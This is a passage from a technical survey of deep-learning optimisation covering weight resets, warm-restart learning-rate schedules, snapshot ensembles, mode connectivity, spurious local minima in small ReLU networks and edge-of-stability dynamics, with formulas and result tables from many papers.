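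These resets keep the weights from reaching a minimum of the training loss, rather than helping them escape one. This helps because the gradient from the wrong labels leads the weights towards that minimum, where the network fits those labels. In the small network, resetting only the last layers, where most of the memorising takes place, worked even better than resetting everything. In the ResNet-34, partial resets did worse than full ones.

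*First passage time in space-dependent stochastic resetting* (Aspman, Mastropietro and Mareček, 2026) is a theoretical study in which returning a particle to a fixed point does little to help it cross a barrier. It analyses a noisy particle on a loss with a shallow minimum at x = 4 and the global minimum at x = 0. The particle starts at x = 6, and every reset returns it there. To reach the global minimum from the shallow one, it must climb a barrier of height 2. Resetting shortened the mean time to reach the global minimum only when the noise strength D was above about 20. At D = 20, the exponential factor for that barrier is e^(2/20), or 1.1, so the barrier barely slows the particle. With weaker noise the barrier matters, but resets only put the particle back behind it. A cold restart differs because each new start has another chance of landing on the right side.

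Aspman and colleagues also find that resets should be rarer close to the target. Their rule uses the size of the gradient to estimate how close the target is, since its position is usually unknown. The gradient is just as small at the shallow minimum, so the rule also makes resets rarer there.

### Resets in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program, or agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its training data come from its own behaviour and change as it improves, so there is no fixed loss surface with minima to escape. One concern is loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to fit new data. A common symptom is dormant neurons, units whose output is close to zero on almost every input.

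A unit that outputs zero on every training example is stuck for the same reason as the single ReLU unit described at the start, and new random weights can make it active again. For such a unit, escaping a bad stationary point is the same as recovering the ability to learn.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measured this ability directly. They trained the network to reproduce its own outputs plus random offsets, and recorded the fraction of the initial error removed in a fixed number of training steps. Their agents learned to control three simulated bodies over a million steps, some with random errors added to the sensor readings. These errors are part of the task and are separate from gradient noise. For some agents, they re-initialised all the networks every 200,000 steps.

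Resets improved final performance on the two harder tasks, and their relative advantage grew as sensor noise increased. On the hardest setting of the four-legged task, most agents that failed to beat random behaviour had lost nearly all their ability to fit new targets. This ability declined again after each reset, but by less each time. On the easiest task, resets did not help, and sensor noise left the networks better able to learn, perhaps because it kept them from settling early on simple behaviour.

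In the four-legged task with the strongest sensor noise, agents without resets also had estimates of future reward that grew wildly, and training never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp consider this instability more damaging than the gradual loss of plasticity. Resets also prevented the instability, so restored plasticity alone cannot explain their benefit in the hardest setting.

Partial resets work when the training goal keeps changing. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes an agent that explores a U-shaped maze without rewards and has to keep adapting as the unexplored region shifts. Without resets, the share of dormant neurons grew and exploration stalled. Periodically mixing the weights with a new random initialisation kept the agent exploring, and stronger mixing led it to cover more of the maze.

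*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) uses "resetting" to mean returning the agent to its starting position in the environment while keeping everything it has learned. This speeds up learning when rewards are rare and hard to find, because it cuts off long, unproductive exploration. It changes the data but does not reset the weights, so it is not evidence about restarting from fresh or partly reset weights.

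Resets can be a problem when the agent has to keep performing while it learns. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, argue that completely re-initialising individual neurons changes the weights suddenly, which can destabilise training. Their method instead scores each neuron by the average size of the gradient on its incoming weights, and at regular intervals pulls every neuron part of the way towards a fresh initialisation. The pull is strongest for neurons that score below their layer's average and gets weaker as scores rise above it.

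They tested partial resets on a simulated ant that ran for 400 million steps while the ground's friction changed every 20 million. They defined a collapse as a lasting drop of at least 4,000 points in the ant's score, and none of the 15 runs with partial resets collapsed. Adam without resets collapsed in more than 40% of runs, as did each method that re-initialised neurons completely. On a sequence of simple video games, partial resets ended with a score of 52.3, though results varied widely between runs. Shrink-and-perturb, which treats every neuron alike, ended at 3.3, barely above plain Adam's 1.9.

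## Restarting the learning rate while keeping the weights

Unlike a cold restart or a partial reset, a warm restart discards nothing the network has learned, because it only raises the learning rate. The best-known version comes from Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *SGDR*, whose title stands for stochastic gradient descent with warm restarts. In each cycle, the learning rate falls along half a cosine wave:

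η = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T)).

Here t is the number of epochs since the last restart and T is the length of the current cycle. The cosine falls from 1 at t = 0, where the rate is η_max, to −1 at t = T, where the rate is η_min. The rate then jumps back to η_max and a new cycle begins.

With a first cycle of 10 epochs, cycles that double in length, a peak of 0.05 and a floor of zero, the schedule runs like this:

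| Cycle length | Rate at 0.05 | Rate at 0.025 | Rate at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | epoch 0 | epoch 5 | epoch 10 |
| 20 epochs | epoch 10 | epoch 20 | epoch 30 |
| 40 epochs | epoch 30 | epoch 50 | epoch 70 |
| 80 epochs | epoch 70 | epoch 110 | epoch 150 |

The restarts come at epochs 10, 30, 70 and 150. Accuracy often drops after a restart, so Loshchilov and Hutter recommend using the weights from the end of the last complete cycle. A run that stops at epoch 200 therefore returns its weights from epoch 150.

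They trained a Wide-ResNet on the CIFAR datasets for 200 epochs with several schedules. These are the median test errors over five runs:

| Schedule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden drops at epochs 60, 120 and 160 | 4.13% | 20.21% |
| One cosine decay over 200 epochs | 3.86% | 19.98% |
| Restart every 50 epochs | 4.17% | 19.99% |
| Cycles of 10, 20, 40 and 80 epochs | 4.03% | 19.58% |

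The doubling cycles reached errors of about 4% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100 two to four times sooner than the schedule with sudden drops. Test error usually falls sharply when the learning rate does, and a short first cycle lowers the rate much earlier, so escape from bad minima is not needed to explain the speedup. With a network twice as wide, a single 50-epoch decay reached about 19% error on CIFAR-100 before any restart. By the end of training, one long decay was slightly better than restarts on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on CIFAR-100. Loshchilov and Hutter wanted good results whenever training stops, and they explicitly do not claim to have seen any effect of multiple minima.

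### Snapshots and the claim of escape

Huang, Li and colleagues (2017) argue in *Snapshot Ensembles* that the low learning rate at the end of a cycle lets the weights settle in a local minimum, and that raising the rate again lets them leave it for another. Their method saves a copy of the weights, called a snapshot, just before each rise and averages the snapshots' predictions at test time. This takes no more training than a single network.

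When Loshchilov and Hutter averaged the predictions of snapshots from epochs 30, 70 and 150 of one run, test error fell from 4.03% to 3.51% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.57% to 17.75% on CIFAR-100. Matching this with separate runs took three networks, each trained for 150 epochs. Averaging predictions from epochs 148, 149 and 150 brought no gain, so the snapshots need to come from different cycles.

Huang and colleagues also compared warm restarts with cold ones, giving both the same total number of epochs. For a 100-layer DenseNet, the test errors were:

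| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary schedule | 3.74% | 19.25% |
| Six cycles, new random weights each time | 4.52% | 18.38% |
| Six cycles, weights kept | 3.44% | 17.41% |

Cold restarts, which begin again from random weights, give more varied networks, but each network trains for only 50 epochs. With a large enough budget, they perform better than restarts that keep the weights. Fully trained independent networks also outperform the same number of snapshots.

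To check whether restarts let the network escape a minimum, Huang and colleagues measured test error along the straight line between each snapshot's weights and the final weights. With cyclic training, the error rose partway along the line for most snapshots. With an ordinary schedule, it did not rise for the last two snapshots, which seemed to share a minimum with the final network. The cyclic snapshots' predictions also differed more from one another than the ordinary schedule's did.

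Snapshot diversity explains why averaging helps, but it does not show whether training crossed a barrier. In the two-weight model from the first section, the solutions (1, 2) and (5, 0) make different predictions, yet the loss is zero along the whole line between them. A barrier can also separate solutions that make identical predictions. With the loss ½(uv − 1)², every path between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) passes through uv = 0, where the loss is ½.

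Raising the learning rate again does not reliably lead to a better minimum. In about half of Huang and colleagues' comparisons, the final network from a cyclic run was no better than one trained with the ordinary schedule.

### Looking for a low path between snapshots

A rise in loss along the straight line between two points is weak evidence of a barrier, because a curved path may avoid the rise. For example, the loss ½(uv − 1)² is zero at both (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), but it is 0.16 at (1.25, 1.25), halfway along the straight line between them. On a path made of two straight segments that meet at (1, 1), the loss never exceeds 0.008, and along the curve uv = 1 it stays at zero.

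Mode connectivity is the existence of such low-loss paths between trained networks. To find one, an algorithm joins two sets of weights with two straight segments that meet at a movable bend, initially halfway between the two sets. It repeatedly picks a random position on the path, computes the loss gradient there, and moves the bend to lower the average loss along the path.

In *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics* (2018), Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues tested the claim that restarts help training escape local minima. They first trained seven VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed in batch size, optimiser, learning-rate schedule, weight decay, initialisation and data augmentation. They found a bent path through weight space from the first network to each of the other six, along which accuracy stayed almost as high as at the ends.

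A VGG-16 was trained with learning-rate cycles of 10, 20, 40 and 80 epochs, and its weights were compared at epochs 30, 70 and 150, the ends of the last three cycles. Along the straight lines from the weights at epochs 30 and 70 to those at epoch 150, the training loss rose well above its value at either end. An ordinary run with sudden drops in the learning rate showed no such rise, so restarts did change the path that training took.

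But the bent path between the snapshots from epochs 70 and 150 had lower training loss than either snapshot. When Gotmare and colleagues plotted the loss on the plane containing both snapshots and the bend, neither snapshot was strictly a local minimum, and the two did not appear to lie in different basins. They conclude that describing restarts as converging to minima and escaping from them may be an oversimplification.

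This is good evidence that training had no significant barrier to cross between those two snapshots, with a barrier defined here as the least rise in loss on any path between them. The plot is weaker evidence because it shows only one plane through a space of millions of dimensions. The test also covers only one architecture on one small dataset. Gotmare and colleagues report that a cosine or linear decay over the whole training budget consistently did well in their experiments, and they suspect that the decay matters more than the restarts.

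### The same rise with and without noise

In full-batch GD, raising the learning rate at a minimum doesn't move the weights unless the new rate exceeds the stability limit of 2 divided by the sharpness. Even then, the weights may stay in the same basin. For example, the shallow minimum of the tilted valley, at y ≈ 0.95, becomes unstable when η exceeds about 1.19. At η = 1.3, GD ends up alternating between y ≈ 0.79 and y ≈ 1.05, far from the saddle at y ≈ 0.10. When the rate falls again, GD returns to the minimum it started from.

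In mini-batch SGD, a higher learning rate also amplifies the noise. With σ² = 1, the exponential factor in the time to escape the valley's shallow minimum is about 600 at η = 0.05 and about 360,000 at η = 0.025, so almost all escapes happen when the rate is near its peak in a cycle. For the deep minimum, the factor at η = 0.05 is about 1.8 million, so a cycle of a few thousand steps can move the weights from the shallow minimum to the deep one but will rarely move them back. Each cycle is a short round of annealing, with a decaying rate like those Ozgul and colleagues studied.

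This mechanism fails when the model fits the training data perfectly, because mini-batch noise then vanishes. Loshchilov and Hutter trained with weight decay and randomly altered images, which make a perfect fit less likely.

Raising the peak learning rate further cannot simply replace the noise missing from full-batch training. Gotmare and colleagues used a peak of 0.05 with batches of 128. Keeping the same ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/b, with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in one batch would require a peak of about 20. They note that the curvature of the loss typically does not allow the learning rate to grow in proportion to a much larger batch.

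### How many restarts a budget allows

More restarts leave less time for each cycle. Elhishi, Roux and d'Aspremont (2026), in *Restart and Adaptive Acceleration in Stochastic Gradient Methods*, work out this tradeoff for stochastic subgradient descent, a version of SGD that also handles losses with kinks. Each restart begins a new run from the current weights with a new step size. Unlike in SGDR, the step size stays constant within a run, and it generally shrinks from one run to the next as the loss falls.

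Suppose the gradient norm is at least c(f − f*)^θ everywhere, where f is the loss, f* is its lowest value, c is a positive constant and θ lies between ½ and 1. The gradient can then be zero only where the loss is lowest, so there are no bad minima or saddles. Any benefit of restarting must come from something other than escaping them.

Divide a budget of T steps equally into N runs, and let Δ₀ be the initial gap between the loss and its minimum, measured on a smoothed version of the loss. The expected final gap is at most

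Δ₀ · (CN/T)^p, with p = (1 − (4θ)^(−N)) / (4θ − 1),

where C is a constant that depends on the problem. Adding runs raises the exponent p, which shrinks the bound, but it also raises CN/T, because each run is shorter. The exponent soon levels off, so a single best N exists. With θ = ½ and T/C = 10,000, the bound gives:

| Number of runs | Restarts | Largest expected gap, as a share of Δ₀ |
|---|---|---|
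| 1 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.17% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.063% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.10% |
| 20 | 19 | 0.20% |

Using four times the best number of runs, N, makes the bound about three times worse, while never restarting makes it 16 times worse. For large budgets the best N grows like ln ln(T/C)/ln(4θ), so squaring the budget in this example adds only about one run.

Elhishi and colleagues also prove that shrinking the step size at every step achieves the same rate without restarts, if the schedule is matched to θ. Restarting is a way to lower the step size without knowing θ exactly.

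For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the final loss first improved and then worsened as the number of restarts grew, at two of the step-size settings. A small language model trained on Shakespeare showed a similar tradeoff. The best number of restarts depended strongly on the overall step size, so the two need to be tuned together.

The cyclic schedule also works best with an intermediate number of cycles, although this result is for ensembles and not for a single network. Huang and colleagues divided 300 epochs of CIFAR-100 training into different numbers of cycles and averaged the snapshots' predictions. Test error was 22.92% with two cycles, 21.89% with eight and 22.16% with ten. On ImageNet, with only 90 epochs, two cycles gave 23.33% and three gave 23.96%, barely better than the 24.01% of a single network.

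### Recent comparisons with a single decay

Cosine decay became standard, but restarts mostly did not. Roni, Chowdhury and Nimi (2026), in *BrachistoneLR*, describe cosine annealing as the default in large-scale training. They compared six schedules in 72 runs on small-image datasets. Three smooth decays ended within 0.06 points of one another in average accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 they beat a constant rate by more than two points. None of the six schedules used restarts.

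Mateen, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Learning Rate Scheduling Strategies Across Heterogeneous Architectures*, compared cosine schedules with and without warm restarts on CIFAR-10. Across 30 kinds of image classifier, accuracy averaged 55.20% with restarts and 54.55% without. They caution against reading much into the ranking of schedules, since seven of the ten schedule families lay within about 1.5 points. The runs also lasted only five epochs. One of the two warm-restart settings had a first cycle of five epochs, so it never restarted, and two of the three settings without restarts were set to decay over 10 or 20 epochs, so they never finished.

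Henheik, Eimer and Lindauer (2025), in *Revisiting Learning Rate Control*, trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs using SGDR's published settings. Accuracy dropped at each restart, and the run finished 7.93 points behind the best method they tried. Tuning the cycle lengths and rates cut this gap to 1.40 points, while Adam at a constant rate finished 0.80 points behind. On a dataset of texture photographs, SGDR ended more than 24 points behind, with or without tuning. They did not test a cosine decay without restarts, so the results show that restarts can be fragile but not how much accuracy they lose relative to one smooth decay.

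*What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest search, which used more than ten million short training runs on CIFAR-10 and over a million on a small language model to find the schedule shapes with the lowest training loss. The best shapes in every family warmed up and then decayed gradually, even in a family that left the curve free to rise or fall at any point. That family had too few adjustable points to express repeated restarts, so the search did not test SGDR directly. The constant schedule was always worst, but among the other families the choice mattered far less than the base learning rate.

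## Do ordinary networks meet bad minima at all?

Noise and restarts can help training escape a bad minimum only if training reaches one. If wide networks almost never stop at a spurious minimum, escape cannot explain why SGD works so well on them. Its advantage would have to come from speed, or from which of many good solutions it reaches. Theorems and experiments support both answers to whether training meets bad minima, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in network size.

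### Networks with no spurious minima

Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that a linear network with two layers of weights, trained on squared error, has no spurious local minima. They conjectured the same for deeper linear networks, and Kawaguchi proved it in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016).

Suppose all the layers are square, and let P = W_L⋯W₂W₁ be the product of the weight matrices. The loss is a convex function of P, with gradient G. By the chain rule, the gradient for the first layer is (W_L⋯W₂)ᵀG. If P is invertible, so is every factor, and the first layer's gradient can be zero only if G is zero. A convex function is at its minimum wherever its gradient is zero, so every critical point with an invertible P is a global minimum. If P is singular, the gradients for all the layers can be zero even when G is not, and showing that the loss still falls in some direction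 takes more work. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) states that, for data of full rank, critical points with a full-rank product are global minima and the rest are saddles.

*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the guarantee of no spurious minima to any convex differentiable loss, provided the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input or the output. If the convex loss has kinks, spurious minima can appear.

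These theorems say little about ReLU networks, for which the positive results rely on width. Let r be the list of errors on the n training examples. Under gradient flow on half the sum of squared errors,

dr/dt = −Kr,

where the entry of K for examples i and j is the dot product of the gradients of the network's outputs on them. If the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above some κ > 0, then ‖r‖² shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2κt), and no spurious minimum can stop it. In a very wide network each weight moves so little that K hardly changes during training.

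*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) proves that GD brings a wide enough two-layer ReLU network to zero training loss at a geometric rate if no two inputs are parallel. The condition matters because doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, so such a network cannot fit some targets for parallel inputs. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves the same for deep networks, and neither proof uses noise.

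Both proofs require networks much wider than those people use. The second paper acknowledges that in realistic networks the number of weights is a large multiple of n, but the width is not. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (2019) comes closer to realistic widths, requiring one hidden layer with width proportional to n while the others grow only like log n. For CIFAR-10, that still means a layer with tens of thousands of units.

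### Small ReLU networks get stuck

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, trained a student network to match a teacher network on Gaussian inputs. The teacher sums the outputs of k ReLU units with orthonormal weight vectors, and the student has the same form. Safran and Shamir computed the exact gradient of the expected loss, so there was no gradient noise. A student with k units can reach zero loss by copying the teacher.

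They ran GD from 1,000 random starts for each size, until the gradient was almost exactly zero. To prove that a stopping point was close to a true local minimum, they used a bound from Taylor's theorem. If the gradient there has length ε, the smallest curvature is λ and B bounds the third derivatives, then at distance t in any direction the loss is higher by at least

t(λt/2 − Bt²/6 − ε).

If this is positive on a small sphere around the point, the lowest point inside the sphere is a local minimum. A computer checked the bound with guaranteed precision. These are the shares of starts that ended at a verified spurious minimum:

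| Teacher units | Student of the same width | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | none |

With 20 units in both the student and the teacher, about 5% of starts succeeded, so cold restarts would need about 20 attempts on average. Adding two units to the student instead would take much less computation. The minima were also fairly good solutions. At 20 units the average loss was 0.033, which is a mean squared error of about 1% of the variance of the teacher's output.

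In the smallest case, with six units, one student unit points away from the teacher unit it should match, with a component of −0.60 along it. The other five nearly match their own teacher units, but each also has a component of 0.31 along the unmatched teacher unit. These components compensate for the mismatched student unit and cancel the gradient that would turn it round, so training stays at the bad minimum.

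Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, found that these minima form families, ordered by how many student units point the wrong way. They followed gradient flow from 10,000 random starts with a 17-unit teacher:

| Units pointing the wrong way | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
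| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

Adding one unit eliminates the simplest trap, but traps with more misdirected units remain in a new form. In the paper's separate comparison of optimisers, GD's success rate with 19 units was only 77.5%, so the size of the last improvement is uncertain. Success also depends on the target. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026), students reached the global minimum most often when the teacher's units were as dissimilar as possible.

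Mini-batch noise does not necessarily help here. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli show that when inputs have many dimensions and the learning rate is small, SGD on fresh examples follows the same path as gradient flow, so it ends in the same traps. Their result does not settle whether SGD would escape with larger steps.

### Bad minima that random starts rarely reach

Extra width does not remove every spurious minimum. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a teacher with two inputs and three ReLU units that point at 0°, 150° and 240°. For this teacher, students of every width from three upwards have a spurious minimum. One unit in the three-unit student's minimum can be split into several that point the same way, which gives another local minimum.

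Zimmermann and colleagues also show how a change of architecture removes such spurious minima. ReLU(z) equals ½|z| + ½z, so every ReLU network is a network of absolute values plus a linear function. In the student's loss, a mismatch between the student's and teacher's linear parts adds a separate penalty. A learned skip connection, which adds a linear function of the input directly to the output, can eliminate that penalty without moving any of the units. With this connection, students at least as wide as the teacher have no spurious minima, provided that all output weights are positive (zero is allowed in the student) and the teacher's units lie in a plane. They caution that these results describe the loss surface and do not imply that any particular algorithm converges.

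*SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) constructs a local minimum with loss above ½ for any linearly separable dataset and any network width. It uses the hinge loss, which is zero once an example is on the correct side with a margin of at least 1. At this minimum, all the ReLU units output zero on at least half the examples, and the network classifies the others with enough margin. Whether SGD reaches a bad local minimum can depend on the network's size. In the paper's example, SGD reaches a global minimum with high probability if the network is large enough, and a bad local minimum with high probability if it is small.

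If SGD did reach the constructed minimum, it would stay there because there would be no noise to move it out, as with the single stuck ReLU unit described earlier. Width protects training here by making SGD unlikely to reach that minimum.

A finite dataset can also create minima that unlimited data would not. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) gives a problem with a kinked loss whose finite-sample version has a spurious minimum with probability above 13.6%, however large the sample, in any fixed dimension of at least four. These minima form near saddles of the unlimited-data loss. The one-weight loss c|x| − x² shows the mechanism. Its first term turns the maximum of −x² at x = 0 into a local minimum for any c > 0. The barrier is only c²/4 high, or 0.000025 at c = 0.01, so ordinary gradient noise with any component along x would cross it easily.

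### Perfect fits that predict badly

A network can also reach zero training loss at a poor solution. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, produced such solutions on purpose. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels, gave every copy a random label and trained the network until it had memorised them. They then trained it on the original images with the correct labels.

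These are the test accuracies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was 100%, or within 0.01 points of it, wherever they reported it:

| Second round of training | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With augmentation and weight penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

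Plain SGD used batches of 128 and an initial learning rate of 0.1, so it had plenty of noise at first. It still moved the weights by only about 20% of their final norm before it fitted the correct labels, and the noise then faded. SGD stayed near the bad start because it reached a perfect fit close by, with no barrier holding it back.

In this experiment, mini-batch noise did not steer training toward good solutions strongly enough to undo a bad start. The random starts all gave nearly the same accuracy, with a spread of about 0.2 points, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training is at risk of reaching bad minima. Liu and colleagues did not run full-batch GD for comparison with SGD, but their table shows that momentum, a penalty on large weights, or training on altered images can each provide most of the benefit that people often credit to mini-batch sampling.

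### Hard problems without bad minima

Training can also fail when there are no spurious minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* studies tree tensor networks, in which each node of a tree combines the vectors from the nodes below it, using a rule that is linear in each vector separately, and passes the result up. If every node has one input, the tree is a chain and the model is a deep linear network. With two inputs per node, the model can compute logical functions such as AND and XOR.

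The paper proves that if a tree tensor network can represent the target exactly, every minimum-norm local minimum is global. Weights are minimum-norm if no smaller weights produce the same output. Gradient flow that starts from minimum-norm weights keeps them minimum-norm, and a weight penalty drives training towards such weights. Without the minimum-norm condition, spurious minima can exist, but from any non-optimal point some path leads to lower loss without the loss ever rising. From a spurious minimum, the loss along this path is constant at first and then falls.

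Even so, gradient descent cannot learn some of these targets in a number of steps polynomial in the number of inputs. The standard example is parity, which asks whether an odd number of the bits in some unknown subset are 1. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets of n bits, and their parity functions, written as ±1, are all uncorrelated with each other. The average squared correlation between these functions and any function of mean square 1 is therefore at most 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a billion for 30 bits, so the gradient contains almost no information about which subset is right. The same limit applies to ReLU networks, and earlier work extends it to mini-batch SGD when batches are not too small and gradients have limited precision.

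The paper suggests very flat saddles as a possible mechanism. It examines the point at which a tree tensor network outputs ½ for both "odd" and "even", whatever the input. To improve on this for the parity of all n inputs, the n/2 nodes at the bottom of the tree and the one at the top must all change together. Moving the weights a distance r can therefore lower the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). For 16 inputs the power is 9, so at r = 0.1 the loss can fall by at most a billionth of that constant.

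Noise lets training escape a strict saddle quickly because the gradient amplifies any small displacement. Suppose instead that the loss falls as s^k along the escape path, where s is the distance travelled. Gradient flow then gives ds/dt = ks^(k−1), and for k > 2 the time to get from s₀ to a distance of about 1 is roughly

1 / (k(k − 2)s₀^(k−2)).

With k = 9 this is about 160,000 from s₀ = 0.1 and 1.6 trillion from s₀ = 0.01, compared with 1.2 and 2.3 for k = 2. Noise therefore has to move the weights most of the way itself, and in many coordinates at once. If each of the nine nodes independently had a one-in-ten chance of being usefully displaced at any moment, all nine would be displaced together in roughly one moment in a billion. Stronger noise would move the weights further, but it would also disrupt whatever the network had already learned.

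This explanation of the slowness is still a proposal. A saddle has no barrier, so the barrier formula's exponential waiting time does not apply, and nobody has rigorously worked out how long noisy training takes to get past saddles of this kind. The two results also concern slightly different problems, since the hardness theorem is about the parity of an unknown subset of the bits and the saddle calculation is about the parity of all of them.

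### A small network that stalled

In *Escaping Local Minima Provably in Non-convex Matrix Sensing*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer of squaring units to tell two species of iris apart. GD and SGD both stalled at a non-zero training loss, so sampling made no visible difference. Adam kept lowering the loss slowly, and an escape step that the team designed lowered it sharply.

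The experiment is only an illustration, on one tiny dataset, and the team did not verify that the stalling point was a local minimum. One of their simpler examples shows why that matters. It has two weights, and its loss works out to

½(x₁⁴ + 4x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴ − 2x₁² − x₂² + 1).

The point x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1/√2, which the paper gives as a local minimum, is a flat saddle. The loss there is 0.375, but it falls to 0.375 − 1.5s⁴ if x₁ moves to a small value s and x₂² decreases to ½ − 2s². This loss has no spurious minima. GD and SGD both failed to leave the point's neighbourhood in the time allowed, and GD that starts with x₁ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1 needs roughly 8,000 steps to get away. The iris network may have been in a similar position.

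### Which traps are plausible at which size

Spurious minima are a real danger for a network only just large enough for its task. In the teacher–student experiments, most random starts ended in one once the teacher had 12 or more units. They probably matter little for a network with several times the capacity it needs to fit its training set. The full-batch ResNet-18 of Geiping and colleagues matched SGD's training loss with more steps and gradient clipping, which would be surprising if bad minima were common. Flat saddles and perfect fits that generalise badly are more plausible problems at that size. It is harder to judge whether bad minima matter for large language models, because the theorems require width to grow with the number of examples, and these models train on far more text than they can memorise.

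To measure this directly, an experimenter would train one architecture at several widths, from many random starts, using full-batch GD until the gradient is almost zero. If a run stopped at a high loss, they would compute the smallest curvature, give the weights a small random push and continue training. A run that returned to the same point would be in a local minimum, and one that drifted away, however slowly, would have been at a saddle. Running SGD from the same starts at the same learning rate would show how often mini-batch sampling avoids or leaves each kind of point.

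Curvature alone would not be enough to rule out a saddle, since the smallest curvature at the flat saddle in the two-weight example is exactly zero. Safran and Shamir's full proof does not scale easily either, as it took up to a few hours per point for networks with at most 400 weights.

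## How much of the gap comes from step size rather than sampling?

A typical comparison sets SGD with a large learning rate against full-batch training with a small one, or against gradient flow. Any difference could then come from the steps or from the sampling. Separating them takes four procedures, compared two at a time:

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow and GD with small steps | How closely short straight segments follow a curve |
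| GD with small steps and GD with large steps | The step size alone |
| GD with large steps and SGD, at the same η | The sampling alone |
| GD with small steps and SGD with large steps | Both at once |

A step is large here if η is close to or above the stability limit of 2 divided by the sharpness. Large steps can lead to flatter minima even without noise, as the loss ½(uv − 1)² shows. From (2, 0.1), gradient flow and GD with η = 0.1 both ended at a sharpness of about 4.45. With η = 0.5, GD is stable only where the sharpness is below 4, so it could not settle at that minimum. It overshot the valley floor several times and converged within about ten steps to (1.57, 0.64), where the sharpness is 2.9. The flattest minimum has a sharpness of 2, so the larger step alone removed nearly two-thirds of the excess sharpness.

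### Sharpness rises until the step size stops it

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) established the pattern for real networks trained with full batches. The sharpness rises during training, a trend called progressive sharpening. While it is below 2/η, GD stays close to gradient flow. Once it passes 2/η, the weights oscillate along the sharpest direction. On a quadratic loss these oscillations would grow forever, but in a network the sharpness hovers around 2/η while the loss keeps falling overall, despite many small rises. This regime is called the edge of stability. Lowering the learning rate partway through training raises the limit, and the sharpness immediately starts climbing towards the new one, which shows that the step size had been holding it down.

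Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, show that with squared error, sharpness under gradient flow levels off only as the loss approaches zero. If it levels off below 2/η, GD at that learning rate never reaches the edge of stability, and large steps make little difference. Sharpness increases more with larger datasets and deeper networks. Under SGD, small batches and high learning rates reduce this increase.

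Nobody has a general explanation for progressive sharpening, but the loss ½(uv − s)², where s is the target, gives a hint. Gradient flow from small, equal weights ends at u² = v² = s, where the sharpness is 2s. Fitting a larger target takes larger weights, which increase the sharpness. Yoo and colleagues generalise s² to a "dataset difficulty", the squared length of the shortest vector of linear coefficients that fits the data. It grows with the number of examples, which matches the greater sharpening on larger datasets.

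Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, examined when the choice of optimiser starts to matter. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096, using ten optimisers and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 1. At low rates, the optimisers produced nearly identical curves of loss and sharpness, once the learning rate was adjusted for how much each one accumulates past gradients. At high rates, the final sharpness was inversely proportional to the learning rate, with the exact level depending on the optimiser. Every run lasted 200,000 steps, so the low-rate runs had mostly just travelled less far along the same path.

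### Why the bounces do not grow forever

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain what keeps GD from diverging. A loss with two weights is enough to show it:

f(x, z) = ½(100 + z)x² − z, with η = 0.02.

This is a valley running along z. The curvature across it is 100 + z, so z measures how far the sharpness exceeds the limit of 2/0.02 = 100. The floor slopes down as z increases, so moving downhill leads into a narrower part of the valley. One GD step changes the weights as follows:

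x → −(1 + 0.02z)x and z → z + 0.02(1 − ½x²).

Suppose x is 0.01 when the sharpness reaches 100. The weights then go through a cycle:

1. **Sharpening.** The bounces are tiny, so z rises by 0.02 per step.
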